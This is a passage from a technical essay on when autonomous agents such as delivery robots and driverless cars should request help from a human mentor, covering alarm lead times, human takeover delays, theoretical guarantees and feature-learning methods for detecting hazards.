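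Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, combine evidence by betting against the expected behaviour. Their benchmark is equilibrium play, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but the same idea works for the guarding game. Start with a stake of 1. Multiply it by 9 whenever the opponent covers the wrong side and divide it by 9 whenever it covers the right one. Against a familiar opponent, the average multiplier is

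0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1

The stake therefore does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the game lasts. Against the new opponent, it passes 100 after three wrong-side replies in a row, rising to 9, then 81, then 729. The first three replies are all on the wrong side about 73% of the time.

The number of observations needed depends on the strategy. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) calculates that identifying a repeating sequence of P moves takes at least P + 1 turns. For an opponent that chooses at random with fixed probabilities, halving the acceptable error roughly quadruples the number of turns. Prior knowledge reduces the number of observations needed. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes a method that models an opponent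 as a mixture of known strategies. When the opponent fits such a mixture, the method needs far fewer games than methods that don't start with a set of known strategies.

Acting on a guess about an opponent also changes how the opponent behaves next. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) trains a classifier to identify the opponent from past play and choose a suitable policy. The classifier's choices then lead to histories of play unlike those it was trained on. Retraining it on the new histories reduces this mismatch, but doesn't prepare the chosen policies for unfamiliar situations.

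*Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* points out that some strategies can't be told apart from the available observations. An opponent might play normally until a particular opening appears, then attack. In the swarm study, a robot that imitates normal behaviour before heading for its target produces a single anomalous action when it switches. If that action is the attack itself, a detector that needs three surprising replies will raise the alarm too late.

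## How much warning a request for help needs

An alarm before contact is useful only if the mentor has time to answer and the agent has time to act on the answer:

T_lead ≥ T_mentor + T_evade

Here T_lead is the lead time, T_mentor is the time from the alarm to the mentor's answer, and T_evade is how long before contact the evasive action must start. In the wrong-way vehicle example, T_mentor was two steps and T_evade, the time allowed for the swerve, was one.

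In more realistic units, suppose the agent and an oncoming vehicle approach each other at a combined 30 metres per second. The mentor takes 2 seconds to answer and the swerve takes 1.5, so the alarm has to come 3.5 seconds before contact, when the two are still 105 metres apart. They cover 60 of those metres while the agent waits for the answer. If the agent computes its score every 0.1 seconds, the alarm has to come 35 steps before contact.

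A falling object leaves less time. It lands after √(2h/g) seconds, where h is the height and g is 9.8 metres per second squared, so a fall from 5 metres takes about 1 second and a fall from 20 metres about 2. Only a fall from at least 60 metres would allow the full 3.5 seconds. Even a detector that sounds the alarm at the moment of release therefore leaves too little time for a human mentor in most falls. The score would have to rise before the fall, for example when a crane swings a load over the agent's path.

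These cases fail for different reasons. If the features leave out the oncoming vehicle, the lead time is zero, and even a mentor who answers instantly can't help. If the object falls from 5 metres, the mentor is too slow, even with better features. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for a delivery drone, listing failing to avoid an obstacle separately from starting to avoid it too late.

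An engineer can use simulation to separate collisions caused by the score from those caused by the mentor's delay. Computing the score from the true positions shows how many collisions remain because of the delay. Replacing the mentor with a program that answers instantly shows how many remain because of the score. If collisions fall only when both changes are made together, the system has both problems.

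### How quickly drivers take over

Most measurements of human response times come from drivers taking back control of a partly automated car. These drivers have an advantage over a mentor in another building because they are already at the wheel. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports mean takeover times ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. These times run from the request until manual driving starts, so the evasive manoeuvre takes additional time.

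Average takeover times understate how long the slowest drivers need. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) uses the same range, drawn from a survey of 129 studies, and notes that each figure is a mean for one test condition. Some drivers may therefore have taken longer than 19.79 seconds. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment without time pressure in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, with a long tail of slow responses.

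An alarm timed for the average driver comes too late for anyone slower. In the simulator study *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 drivers had a mean reaction time of 3.12 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.62. If the times follow a bell curve, a warning of about 4.1 seconds would cover 95% of reactions. At 30 metres per second, the extra second adds about 30 metres to the warning distance.

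The table applies the lead-time condition to these figures, keeping the closing speed of 30 metres per second and the 1.5-second swerve.

| Response time used | Seconds | Lead time needed | Distance at alarm | Steps of 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2.00 | 3.50 s | 105 m | 35 |
| Average across studies | 2.72 | 4.22 s | 127 m | 43 |
| Mean in the simulator study | 3.12 | 4.62 s | 139 m | 47 |
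| Slowest mean for a test condition | 19.79 | 21.29 s | 639 m | 213 |
| Slowest takeover without time pressure | 25.70 | 27.20 s | 816 m | 272 |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic for an emergency. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, the survey of 129 studies, found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent. They were also faster when they had no handheld device, had already practised a takeover, or received a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. Times varied more in conditions where the average was slower, so a designer who expects a slow mentor needs a larger safety margin on top of the longer average.

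Real cars sometimes give far less warning than drivers need. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two vehicles in situations that their lane-keeping systems could not handle. One issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. A driver who needs 2.72 seconds to respond would do so more than 2 seconds after either car had left its lane.

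### Remote helpers for driverless cars

Driverless cars have remote helpers whose job resembles the mentor's. In early 2026, Aurora (2026) and six other companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about these helpers. Waymo's letter gives the average time from a car's request to the helper's advice as "a matter of seconds", including the helper's review of the situation. None of the letters gives a more precise figure for the whole exchange.

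The companies were more forthcoming about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and helper. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* lists these one-way figures:

- Waymo's typical delay is 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States and 250 for those abroad.
- May Mobility's is 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500.
- Nuro's is 200 milliseconds.
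- Motional's is 300 milliseconds from car to helper and 80 in the other direction.
- Zoox's worst case is 333 milliseconds.

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for the delay in reaching a remote helper. At Waymo's typical delay for helpers abroad, a signal's round trip takes about half a second, during which a vehicle closing on a hazard at 30 metres per second gets 15 metres nearer. That matters, but the helper probably takes longer to think than the signal takes to travel.

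The companies don't rely on helpers to prevent collisions. Waymo writes that its requests "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance", and that the car usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. Zoox also doesn't require its helpers to respond in time to avoid a collision. If nobody answers an Aurora truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars typically stop or slow to a crawl before requesting help.

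Markey's office argues that latency could decide the outcome if a car needs advice to escape a life-threatening situation, and notes that no federal standard limits the delay. The companies' answer depends on the car detecting the danger and reaching safety by itself. If so, remote help can resolve a confusing road closure but cannot protect against a fast-approaching hazard that the car's own system has missed.

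Response time also depends on how many other cars are requesting help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 helpers on duty for some 3,000 cars. If each request occupies a helper for 20 seconds, the 70 helpers can handle 210 requests a minute, or one from each car about every 14 minutes. A novelty score with a 1% false alarm rate, computed ten times a second, would send a false request from each car every 10 seconds on average. Lowering the threshold to get earlier alarms also produces more false ones, which can lengthen the queue and delay the answers.

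### When a collision becomes inevitable

Sometimes the agent can no longer avoid a collision, even though nothing has touched it yet. Robotics researchers call a state an inevitable collision state if every possible sequence of the agent's future actions leads to a collision.

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a barrier across the whole road, and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration, which gives 400/16 = 25 metres. At 20 metres from the barrier, a crash is inevitable, although braking would still cut the impact speed from 20 to about 9 metres per second.

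Suppose the car keeps its speed while it waits 2 seconds for a mentor. It covers 40 metres in that time, so it has to ask at least 65 metres from the barrier. Between 65 and 25 metres, it can still stop by itself, but waiting for help would cause a crash. If it asks in this range, it should brake at once instead of waiting.

T_evade can be shorter than the manoeuvre itself. In the example, the car takes 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop, but at its original speed it would cover those 25 metres in 1.25 seconds. It therefore has to start braking at least 1.25 seconds before it would otherwise hit the barrier.

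A novelty score built on controllable features does not rise as the car approaches the 25-metre mark, because the steering and brakes still work as usual there. If the score rises only at contact, it rises some time after the collision became inevitable.

With a moving hazard, the warning needed also depends on what the hazard might do. A robot beside a van's path may be safe if the van drives straight but have no escape if it turns. A designer who allows for every possible turn has to treat many more states as dangerous, so the robot must ask for help earlier. Assuming that the van will drive straight requires less warning, but the robot may then ask too late.

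### What the theorems guarantee

The theory of asking for help bounds how much more risk an agent takes than its mentor. The impossibility proof in the first paper by Plaut and colleagues shows how small risks add up when the agent rarely asks. The proof divides the range of situations into sections, and in each section one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky.

In a run of a million steps, with 10,000 sections and a constant L of 1, a single mistake adds at most 0.00005 to the chance of catastrophe. But an agent that has to guess in nearly every section is wrong about half the time, and its chance of surviving the whole run is about four in a million. With a million sections, each mistake adds so little risk that an agent that is wrong at every step would still survive about 78% of the time. The worst case therefore needs more sections than questions, but few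 enough sections that the risk from mistakes adds up. This worst case applies even to an agent that has perfect distances and knows every situation in advance.

The positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known, learnable family. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, which limits how often the agent is wrong. The distance check limits how much each error can cost. In the sequel, Plaut and colleagues express this as

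added risk ≤ L × ε × R

Here ε is the distance threshold and R is a bound on the expected number of wrong actions. If L is 1, ε is 0.001 and R is 20, the agent adds at most 0.02 to the mentor's risk.

The sequel extends the guarantee to reward. Over T steps, the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most T + 1 times the bound on added risk. This works because an agent that stays close to the mentor's safe choices also tends to reach the same kinds of situations.

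These guarantees require the agent to ask many questions. Besides asking in unfamiliar situations, the sequel's algorithm asks at random with probability T^(−1/(2n+2)) at each step, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features. For a million steps, the probability is 10% with two features and 53% with ten. At ten steps a second, the run would last about 28 hours, and the mentor would receive one random question a second with two features and more than five with ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

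A guarantee relative to the mentor also doesn't protect against the mentor's own mistakes. According to Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote helper gave it incorrect information. An agent that copied such a mentor perfectly would have no added risk by this measure.

### Why zero distance breaks the guarantee

The bound on the cost of each mistake depends on local generalization, the assumption that a mentor's action carries over to similar situations at a cost proportional to distance. If the agent measures distance with an encoder φ, the assumption becomes

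|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖

As before, μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and m is the mentor's policy. If φ leaves out the oncoming van, no value of L satisfies this for the yard with the van and the yard without it. Suppose the van is there, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.99 if the car swerves and 0.10 if it drives on. The left side is then 0.89, but the right side is L × 0.

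The same calculation shows why leaving out distractors is harmless. If s is the yard with leaves blowing and s′ is the yard without them, the mentor drives on in both, so the left side is also zero and the inequality holds. Aliasing breaks the assumption only when the mentor's actions in the two situations differ in safety.

If the van changes the features by only 0.01, the inequality can hold again, but L has to be at least 89. For a million steps and two features, the sequel sets ε to 0.01, so the loss from a single mistake could be as large as 89 × 0.01 = 0.89. To limit that loss to 0.01, the designer would have to divide ε by 89, which would multiply the term in the question bound that grows like (D/ε)ⁿ by 89², or about 7,900.

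Plaut and colleagues write that their algorithm needs only the distance to the nearest relevant earlier situation, not the encoding itself. But that distance must come from an encoding that satisfies the assumption, and an encoder that aliases the van doesn't satisfy it. When the agent plans to drive on, it finds an earlier situation at distance zero in which the mentor also drove on, so it treats the present one as familiar.

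Aliasing can also undermine the limit on the number of mistakes. The theorems treat the mentor as a fixed rule that gives one action for each state, and the sequel assumes that the agent observes the full state. If the agent receives only the encoder's features, it sees the mentor drive on in one case and swerve in another, even though the features are identical. No policy based on those features can match both actions, so the learnable family can't contain the mentor's true policy.

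### When the mentor's answer arrives

The guarantees also assume that asking takes no time. In the first paper, the agent observes a situation, asks, and benefits from the mentor's action in the same step. The sequel makes the order explicit: the agent observes the state, decides whether to ask, receives any answer, and then acts, with no change in the state in between.

That assumption suits a software agent that can delay deleting a record without causing harm, but not the agent facing the oncoming vehicle. With steps of 0.1 seconds and a mentor who takes 2 seconds, the answer arrives 20 steps late. Making each step 2 seconds long doesn't help, because the vehicles would get 60 metres closer in one step. A swerve that was safe when the mentor saw the image may no longer be safe when the agent carries it out.

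The sequel shows how much the timing matters. It starts from a standard learning model in which the agent sees the mentor's answer only after acting. The answer can improve later choices but can't prevent the present mistake. This is acceptable in that model, where no mistake is catastrophic. To avoid catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues switch to a model in which the agent sees the answer before acting.

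In unfamiliar situations, their algorithm immediately copies the mentor's action. In familiar ones, it asks at random, but only to learn, and carries out its own planned action whatever the mentor replies. If the encoder represents a scene with an oncoming van the same way as a familiar scene without one, the algorithm as written could receive the answer "swerve" and drive on. A designer could easily make it follow the answer, but the random question would still have to come early enough for the car to avoid the van.

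The first paper's risk measure also needs care around inevitable collision states, because it compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. If the designer counts a catastrophe only at impact, an agent that drives into an inevitable collision state adds no risk by this measure, since the mentor would also crash from there. The designer therefore has to count entry into that state as the catastrophe. The sequel's reward measure handles this better by comparing the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and makes every choice independently. If the mentor would have avoided the inevitable collision state, the agent's lost reward counts against it.

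To extend the guarantees to slow mentors, a theory would have to specify what the agent does while it waits and how risky that is. Stopping is reasonable when the obstacle is a barrier and there is room to brake, but it doesn't protect the delivery robot from a van heading straight for it. In that case, the robot has to either start evading the van without the mentor or ask for help while it still has time to wait, which requires features that reflect the danger several steps before it arrives.

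## Features that look several steps ahead

One-step training leaves out the van because the van doesn't yet affect the robot's next movement. But the van may well affect where the robot is three seconds later, so an obvious remedy is to train over longer stretches of time. Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, using a wall as an example. One-step features can register the wall just before the agent crashes into it, but not when the agent is farther away.

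### Guessing an action from a later outcome

The most direct extension is a k-step inverse model, which guesses an action from observations k steps apart. Lamb and colleagues call their version AC-State. It minimises

L = −log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ), k)

Here f is the encoder, xₜ and xₜ₊ₖ are the two observations, and aₜ is the first action after xₜ. The model predicts only aₜ, not the actions in between. For each training example, AC-State draws k at random between 1 and a maximum K. The bottleneck limits f to a set of discrete codes.

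A longer gap between pictures can lead the delivery robot's model to learn features that include the van. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at each step to choose between driving one metre and stopping, and its wheels never slip. A one-step model doesn't need information about the van, because the robot's movement already reveals the action. But suppose the second picture comes 35 steps later, when the robot has moved five metres and a van is pinning it in place. If the van arrived after ten steps, the robot drove on five of those ten, so the chance that its first action was "drive" is 50%. If the van arrived after twenty steps, the chance is 5/20, or 25%. The final picture is the same in both cases, so the model can predict the first action better if the features of the first picture include the van's distance.

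The maximum gap K also limits how early the warning can come. If the van is more than K steps from contact, it affects no outcome the model has to explain, and it cancels out of Bayes' rule as before. With steps of 0.1 seconds, K must be at least 35 to give the 3.5 seconds of warning needed in the oncoming-vehicle example. The training data must also contain collisions, or something close to them.

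Raising K to 35 gives the encoder only a weak incentive to represent a distant van. With no van in the yard, the robot's movement after one step removes all 0.69 nats of uncertainty about the coin toss. Its position after 35 steps removes only about 0.014 nats of uncertainty about the first toss, because that position is the sum of 35 tosses. The incentive is weaker still because only one training pair in 35 spans the full gap. Rudolph and colleagues make the general point that if actions are random and the agent can return to earlier places, a distant outcome provides little information about the first action.

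Rudolph and colleagues tested a k-step model on random data in a grid maze, where the agent lost one point per step until it reached the goal. An agent that started from the k-step features finished training with an average return of −49.4, barely better than the −50 for never arriving, while one that started from one-step features reached −12.6. They conclude that k-step methods in practice need recordings of purposeful behaviour.

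Purposeful behaviour can mislead the model in another way. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) warns that multi-step inverse models remain vulnerable to distractors that are correlated with things the agent influences. Its own method breaks these correlations by choosing actions at random, but a k-step model trained on random actions would again have a weak signal to learn from. In a variant by Lamb and colleagues, the agent takes one random action and then follows a planned route to a rarely visited place, and the model has to guess only the random action. They designed this variant for exploration and didn't test whether it helps features capture a distant hazard.

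### What the guarantee covers

AC-State is meant to discard anything that evolves independently of the actions and never interacts with the agent. Lamb and colleagues tested this with nine mazes side by side, each containing one agent. After 3,000 training samples, the features identified the controlled agent's position almost perfectly and discarded the other eight agents. This was correct because none of the eight could enter the controlled agent's maze.

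A van that can hit the robot is not exogenous in this sense, so the features should include it. But the theorem behind AC-State relies on assumptions that fail when the van is dangerous. It assumes that the part of the state the features must capture changes deterministically, and that the agent can get from any such state to any other. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out unsafe environments, such as those where a robot can become permanently stuck or damaged. A request for help matters most in those environments.

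Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found two flaws in AC-State that arise even when its assumptions hold. Both concern how the proof separates two states, which relies on a starting point from which the agent can reach either one in exactly k steps. At the smallest such k, the two routes must begin with different actions, so the model must distinguish the destinations to predict the first action.

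Lamb and colleagues assumed that k never has to exceed D, the number of steps between the two states furthest apart. Levine and colleagues give a four-state example in which D is 3 but k has to be 4. They prove that 2D² + D steps are enough whenever a suitable starting point exists, and that AC-State can fail in some worlds even when K is about D²/2. For D = 10, these figures are 210 and about 50.

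The second flaw is that a suitable starting point may not exist. Suppose an agent moves around a circle of six positions, going one place clockwise or anticlockwise at every step. Opposite positions are three places apart, so from any starting point the agent can reach one of them only in an odd number of steps and the other only in an even number, and no value of k allows both. Lamb and colleagues use this circle to show that a one-step model can merge opposite positions without losing accuracy. By Levine and colleagues' argument, Lamb and colleagues' own multi-step model can merge them too.

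An approaching van creates a similar problem. If the van moves at a steady speed, the start determines its distance after k steps, whatever the robot does. No start can therefore lead to both a van at four metres and one at forty in the same number of steps. The model may still distinguish the two distances as starting points, as it did when the van pinned the robot, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

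To remedy this, Levine and colleagues add a forward model that predicts the next features from the present features and the action, and they also train the encoder on this model's error. States with different futures then need different features, even if no single starting state leads to both. In a maze with periodic movement, the combined method learned a usable encoder in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 for AC-State. Both methods succeeded in all 20 runs on the original maze.

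Levine and colleagues call the failures edge cases because AC-State should work with K = D if the agent can stay put in even one state. A delivery robot can usually stop, but the van keeps moving, so a state that includes the van's position keeps changing.

The forward model may help more with hazards than with mazes. Predicting the robot's position at contact requires features that include the van one step earlier. Predicting those features requires the van in the features a step before that, and so on back to the moment the van came into view. Unlike the inverse model's K steps, this chain has no built-in limit. Levine and colleagues' guarantee could cover a shuttle that circles the yard on a fixed timetable and sometimes blocks the robot without damaging it. It doesn't cover a van that swerves unpredictably or wrecks the robot.

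### Action-bisimulation

Rudolph and colleagues avoid choosing a fixed k. They first train a one-step encoder ψ with the inverse loss and, in most of their experiments, a penalty that keeps it close to minimal. They then define a distance between states that also counts differences in the future. In simplified form, it is

d(s₁, s₂) = (1 − c) ‖ψ(s₁) − ψ(s₂)‖ + c × E[d(s₁′, s₂′)]

Here s₁′ and s₂′ are the states that follow s₁ and s₂ when the agent takes the same action in both, E is the average over random actions, and c, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the future. If the next states are uncertain, the full version compares their probability distributions. A second encoder then learns features whose distances match d. The structure of d comes from reward-based bisimulation, with one-step features in place of rewards.

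Let s₁ be the yard with a van n steps from contact, and s₂ the same yard without it. Before contact, ψ is the same for both, so the first term is zero and each step further back multiplies the distance by c. If random actions lead to contact with probability p, then

d ≈ p × cⁿ × d₀

where d₀ is the distance at contact. The table shows the longest warning, in steps, for an alarm that sounds when d reaches a tenth of d₀.

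| c | Contact certain (p = 1) | Contact half the time (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 21 | 15 |
| 0.95 | 44 | 31 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 160 |

The oncoming-vehicle example requires looking 35 steps ahead. A discount factor of 0.90 is too low for this even if contact is certain, and 0.95 is enough only if the probability of contact is at least about 60%. Rudolph and colleagues used 0.75 in a maze with continuous movement, 0.95 in simulated houses and 0.99 in the grid maze. The length of a step differs between these environments, so the discount factors don't translate directly into seconds.

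The probability p depends on whether the agent approaches the hazard or the hazard approaches the agent. An agent that picks one of four directions at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of walking straight to a wall ten squares away. If a van is driving at the agent, however, p can remain high, because an agent that moves at random tends to stay roughly where it is. Action-bisimulation might therefore register an approaching van from further away than a wall.

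Setting c close to 1 lengthens the warning, but Rudolph and colleagues report that a very large c can make the encoder unstable. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, and the encoder learns from its own predictions about them. The low threshold is also a problem. If a collision throws the robot two metres off course and feature distance is proportional to physical distance, a threshold of a tenth of d₀ would also set off the alarm whenever the robot was more than 20 centimetres from every stored position.

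The recursion can only pass back to earlier steps what ψ captures at contact. Rudolph and colleagues give the example of a screen that shows the agent's last action in one corner. The inverse model can read the action there and ignore everything else, including the agent. If a collision doesn't change what ψ captures then or later, d₀ is zero, and so is the distance at every earlier step. A red light never changes what the car's controls do, so the distances are zero there too, for any c. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that their features can miss uncontrollable things that matter only for reward, such as the location of a goal.

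### The obstacle tests

Rudolph and colleagues measured how the features respond to obstacles in the 15-by-15 grid maze. Each episode began with 20 randomly placed two-by-two blocks, which did not move during the 50 steps. The researchers trained the encoders on a million random transitions, then added or removed a single obstacle at each location around the agent and recorded how much the features changed.

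The one-step features responded only to obstacles directly next to the agent, while the action-bisimulation features also responded to more distant ones. Their range grew as c rose from 0.25 to 0.99. When the agent was confined to a corridor, obstacles outside it had little effect. This is good evidence that the recursion extends the horizon and still filters out what the agent cannot reach. But the results are maps and plots of sensitivity, with no number for how much of the response remains after a given number of steps. The edge of the grid is only seven squares from the centre in a straight line, so the test couldn't confirm a 35-step warning.

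The obstacles were also fixed, so the agent came closer to them only through its own actions. With a van, the forward model would have to predict how the van moves, which requires features that include both its speed and its position. Rudolph and colleagues did not test moving hazards or compute a novelty score.

The researchers tested whether the features help an agent learn to navigate. Agents learned faster with action-bisimulation than with one-step features, but the final results were similar (−14.3 against −12.6 in the grid maze, and 0.775 against 0.772 in the simulated houses). This speed advantage was much larger in a maze with video clips playing in the background. The researchers suspect that one-step training had led the encoder to mostly ignore obstacles. The k-step features in that test grouped states with similar backgrounds, perhaps because consecutive video frames resemble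 each other, so a novelty score built on them might respond to the video.

Agents could change the encoder while learning these tasks, so the final returns don't show what the features contained beforehand. An alarm that used a frozen encoder could not recover missing information this way.

### Empowerment

Bastankhah and colleagues study features that come from empowerment, a measure of how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. The agent learns a set of skills, each a different way of behaving, and tries to make the outcome reveal which skill it used:

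empowerment(s₀) = max I(Z; S⁺ | s₀)

Here s₀ is the starting state, Z is the skill, S⁺ is a later state, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The maximum is over how often the agent uses each skill. A model predicts the skill from two sets of features. The forward features describe the starting state and group states that give the agent the same control over what follows. The backward features describe the outcome and group states that the agent reaches in the same ways.

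The paper illustrates the difference with a door that is open or locked by chance. The agent takes the same actions to reach the spot beside the door in either case, so the backward features are the same. The forward features differ because an open door lets the agent reach more places. The door is a useful comparison for the van because the agent doesn't control whether the door is open.

Bastankhah and colleagues' Proposition 5.8 states when the backward features capture everything relevant to control, meaning both the controllable part y and the uncontrollable but relevant part w. It requires two conditions:

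- The relevant part of the state must change deterministically.
- For any two relevant states, there must be a start from which the agent can reach both in exactly n steps.

The best set of skills then includes at least one skill that leads to the first state and at least one that leads to the second. Because nothing is random, no skill leads from that start to both states. The two outcomes therefore indicate different skills, so the model needs different features for them.

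An approaching van doesn't meet these conditions. As with AC-State, a steadily moving van can be in only one position n steps after a given start. More generally, if w is deterministic, each start leads to only one value of w after n steps, because its next value depends only on its present value. The second condition can therefore hold only if w has the same value in every state, so the proposition protects only the controllable part.

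If the van might turn left or right at random, a single start can lead to several van positions, but the first condition fails. Proposition 5.7 proves that the forward and backward features together can then miss something relevant. In the proof, the agent is equally likely to reach states H and K, whatever it does. From either state, one action always leads to J and another always leads to L. A third action leads to L 80% of the time from H but only 50% from K. Skills that maximise empowerment never use the third action, because it only mixes the results of the other two. H and K therefore get the same features. If L were a collision, the third action would be much riskier in H, but a distance-based score on these features would be the same for both states.

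If the conditions fail, the guarantee no longer holds, but the features may still include the van. A van about to pin the robot leaves it fewer places to reach, much as a locked door does, so the forward features could change before contact. How early they change would depend on how far ahead the skills run, because a van that arrives after a skill has ended doesn't affect that skill's outcome.

Bastankhah and colleagues' tests of whether the features keep relevant information don't settle this, because neither test included an object that moved independently and could block the agent. The first test used 50 random deterministic worlds of five states each that met the conditions of Proposition 5.8, and no two states in the same world had the same backward features. In the second, a linear probe recovered the agent's coordinates almost perfectly in a simulated maze with added noise.

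## Scores that take uncontrollable hazards into account

Training over more steps helps only with hazards that eventually limit what the agent can do, so the features can omit a red light however long the horizon is. Engineers can also make a score respond to hazards by keeping more of the image in the features, training on rewards or failures, adding separate features for uncontrollable things, or estimating danger directly.

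### Keeping more of the picture

An encoder that has to reconstruct the picture from its features makes an error if it leaves out the van. In *Denoised MDPs*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) sort information by whether the agent controls it and whether it affects reward, and they conclude that reconstruction keeps all four kinds. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent choosing actions step by step.) A novelty score built on such features can respond to the van, but also to the leaves. The encoder may still drop small hazards, because the usual loss adds up errors over pixels. The twenty-pixel van from the noisy-TV example covers about 1% of the picture, so if the encoder has limited capacity, dropping the van adds little to the loss.

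Predicting the next features instead of the next picture gives less protection. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this in a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball to a goal. In each episode, a block stood in one of seven places, in full view of the camera. It never moved, so it was easy to predict. They trained the encoder on next-feature prediction and inverse dynamics together, using the model from *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*.

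The researchers then made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The distance between the features of two paired scenes was typically about 1/100,000 of the distance between the features of scenes from different pairs. A distance-based score can't change by more than the features do, so it would be practically the same for both scenes in a pair.

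Some methods stop the encoder from merging different inputs. A well-known one is SNGP, short for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, which limits how far each layer can stretch or squeeze distances and bases its uncertainty on the distance to the training data. In idealised form, the constraint is

L₁ d(s, s′) ≤ ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(s, s′)

where d is the distance between inputs, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. Now let s and s′ differ only in the hazard, so that s = (y, w₁, e) and s′ = (y, w₂, e). An encoder that ignores the hazard gives both the same features, which makes the middle term zero. But if the van is visible, the two pictures differ, so d(s, s′) is positive and so is the left-hand term. No encoder can satisfy the lower bound and also ignore w.

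The bound carries over to the score:

u(s) = minᵢ ‖φ(s) − φ(sᵢ)‖ ≥ L₁ minᵢ d(s, sᵢ)

The wrong-way vehicle in lane 2 had a raw-state score of 3. If L₁ is 0.5, the feature score is at least 1.5 from the moment the vehicle appears, well above the threshold of half a lane. If L₁ is 0.1, the feature score is only guaranteed to be at least 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the alarm may not go off.

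The same argument applies to distractors. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their empowerment features ignore e entirely, and the lower bound rules this out too. Pixel distance is a poor guide to importance. A cloud that darkens all 1,764 pixels by a tenth of the brightness range moves the picture by a distance of 4.2, while the twenty-pixel van moves it by 2.2. The constraint therefore guarantees a larger minimum response to the cloud than to the van. Measuring d on a depth scan instead of pixels would remove the cloud's effect on the distance, but not the effect of the leaves. If the training data already contained vans on a collision course, the raw distance is small and the bound guarantees nothing.

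### Learning from rewards and failures

Labels can separate vans from leaves, as the reward labels in Pendharkar's experiment separated relevant from irrelevant patches. Reward-based bisimulation does this by comparing the rewards that follow from two states. If driving on leads to a collision in n steps, with a penalty of 1, and the same yard without the van carries no penalty, the distance between the two states is γⁿ, where γ is the weight on the future. The oncoming-vehicle example needs 35 steps of warning. At n = 35, the distance is 0.70 if γ is 0.99 but 0.025 if γ is 0.9. Unlike action-bisimulation, this distance also separates a red light from a green one, because driving on at red lowers the reward.

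That calculation compares the two states under the same bad action. Wang, Du and colleagues point out that the full distance is hard to compute, and that researchers can generally learn only a version tied to the agent's current policy, which loses the theoretical guarantee. That version can make a weaker alarm. If the policy always dodges the van, with a penalty of 0.02, the distance shrinks from γⁿ to about 0.02γⁿ. The van therefore stands out less when the driver in the training data is more competent.

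Failures alone can also serve as labels. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, trained simulated robots whose only safety signal was one bit, which recorded whether an episode had ended in failure. An extra network estimates what they call survival mass:

Z(s, a) = Σₕ (1 − γ) γʰ⁻¹ P(no failure by step h)

This is the chance that the agent is still running at a randomly chosen future step, with nearer steps more likely to be chosen. The researchers train the network by drawing such a step for each recorded moment and labeling it 1 if the agent survived until then and 0 if it didn't.

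Survival mass, Z, would make a natural alarm. If the agent has exactly L safe steps left, Z is 1 − γᴸ. With γ at 0.99, Z is 0.30 with 35 safe steps left and 0.03 with three. An alarm set to sound when Z falls below 0.5 would do so with 68 safe steps left, or nearly seven seconds at ten steps a second.

Li and colleagues used the estimate to improve the robots' policies, not to ask for help. Average survival rose in all twelve tasks. In one humanoid task, adding the survival term alone raised average survival from 114 steps to 397, out of a possible 1,000. The gain was smaller in a driving task with moving hazards, where the full method raised it from 465 steps to 556. The robots had a simulated laser scanner that detected obstacles, so these results don't show that failure labels can restore information about a hazard that the features have lost.

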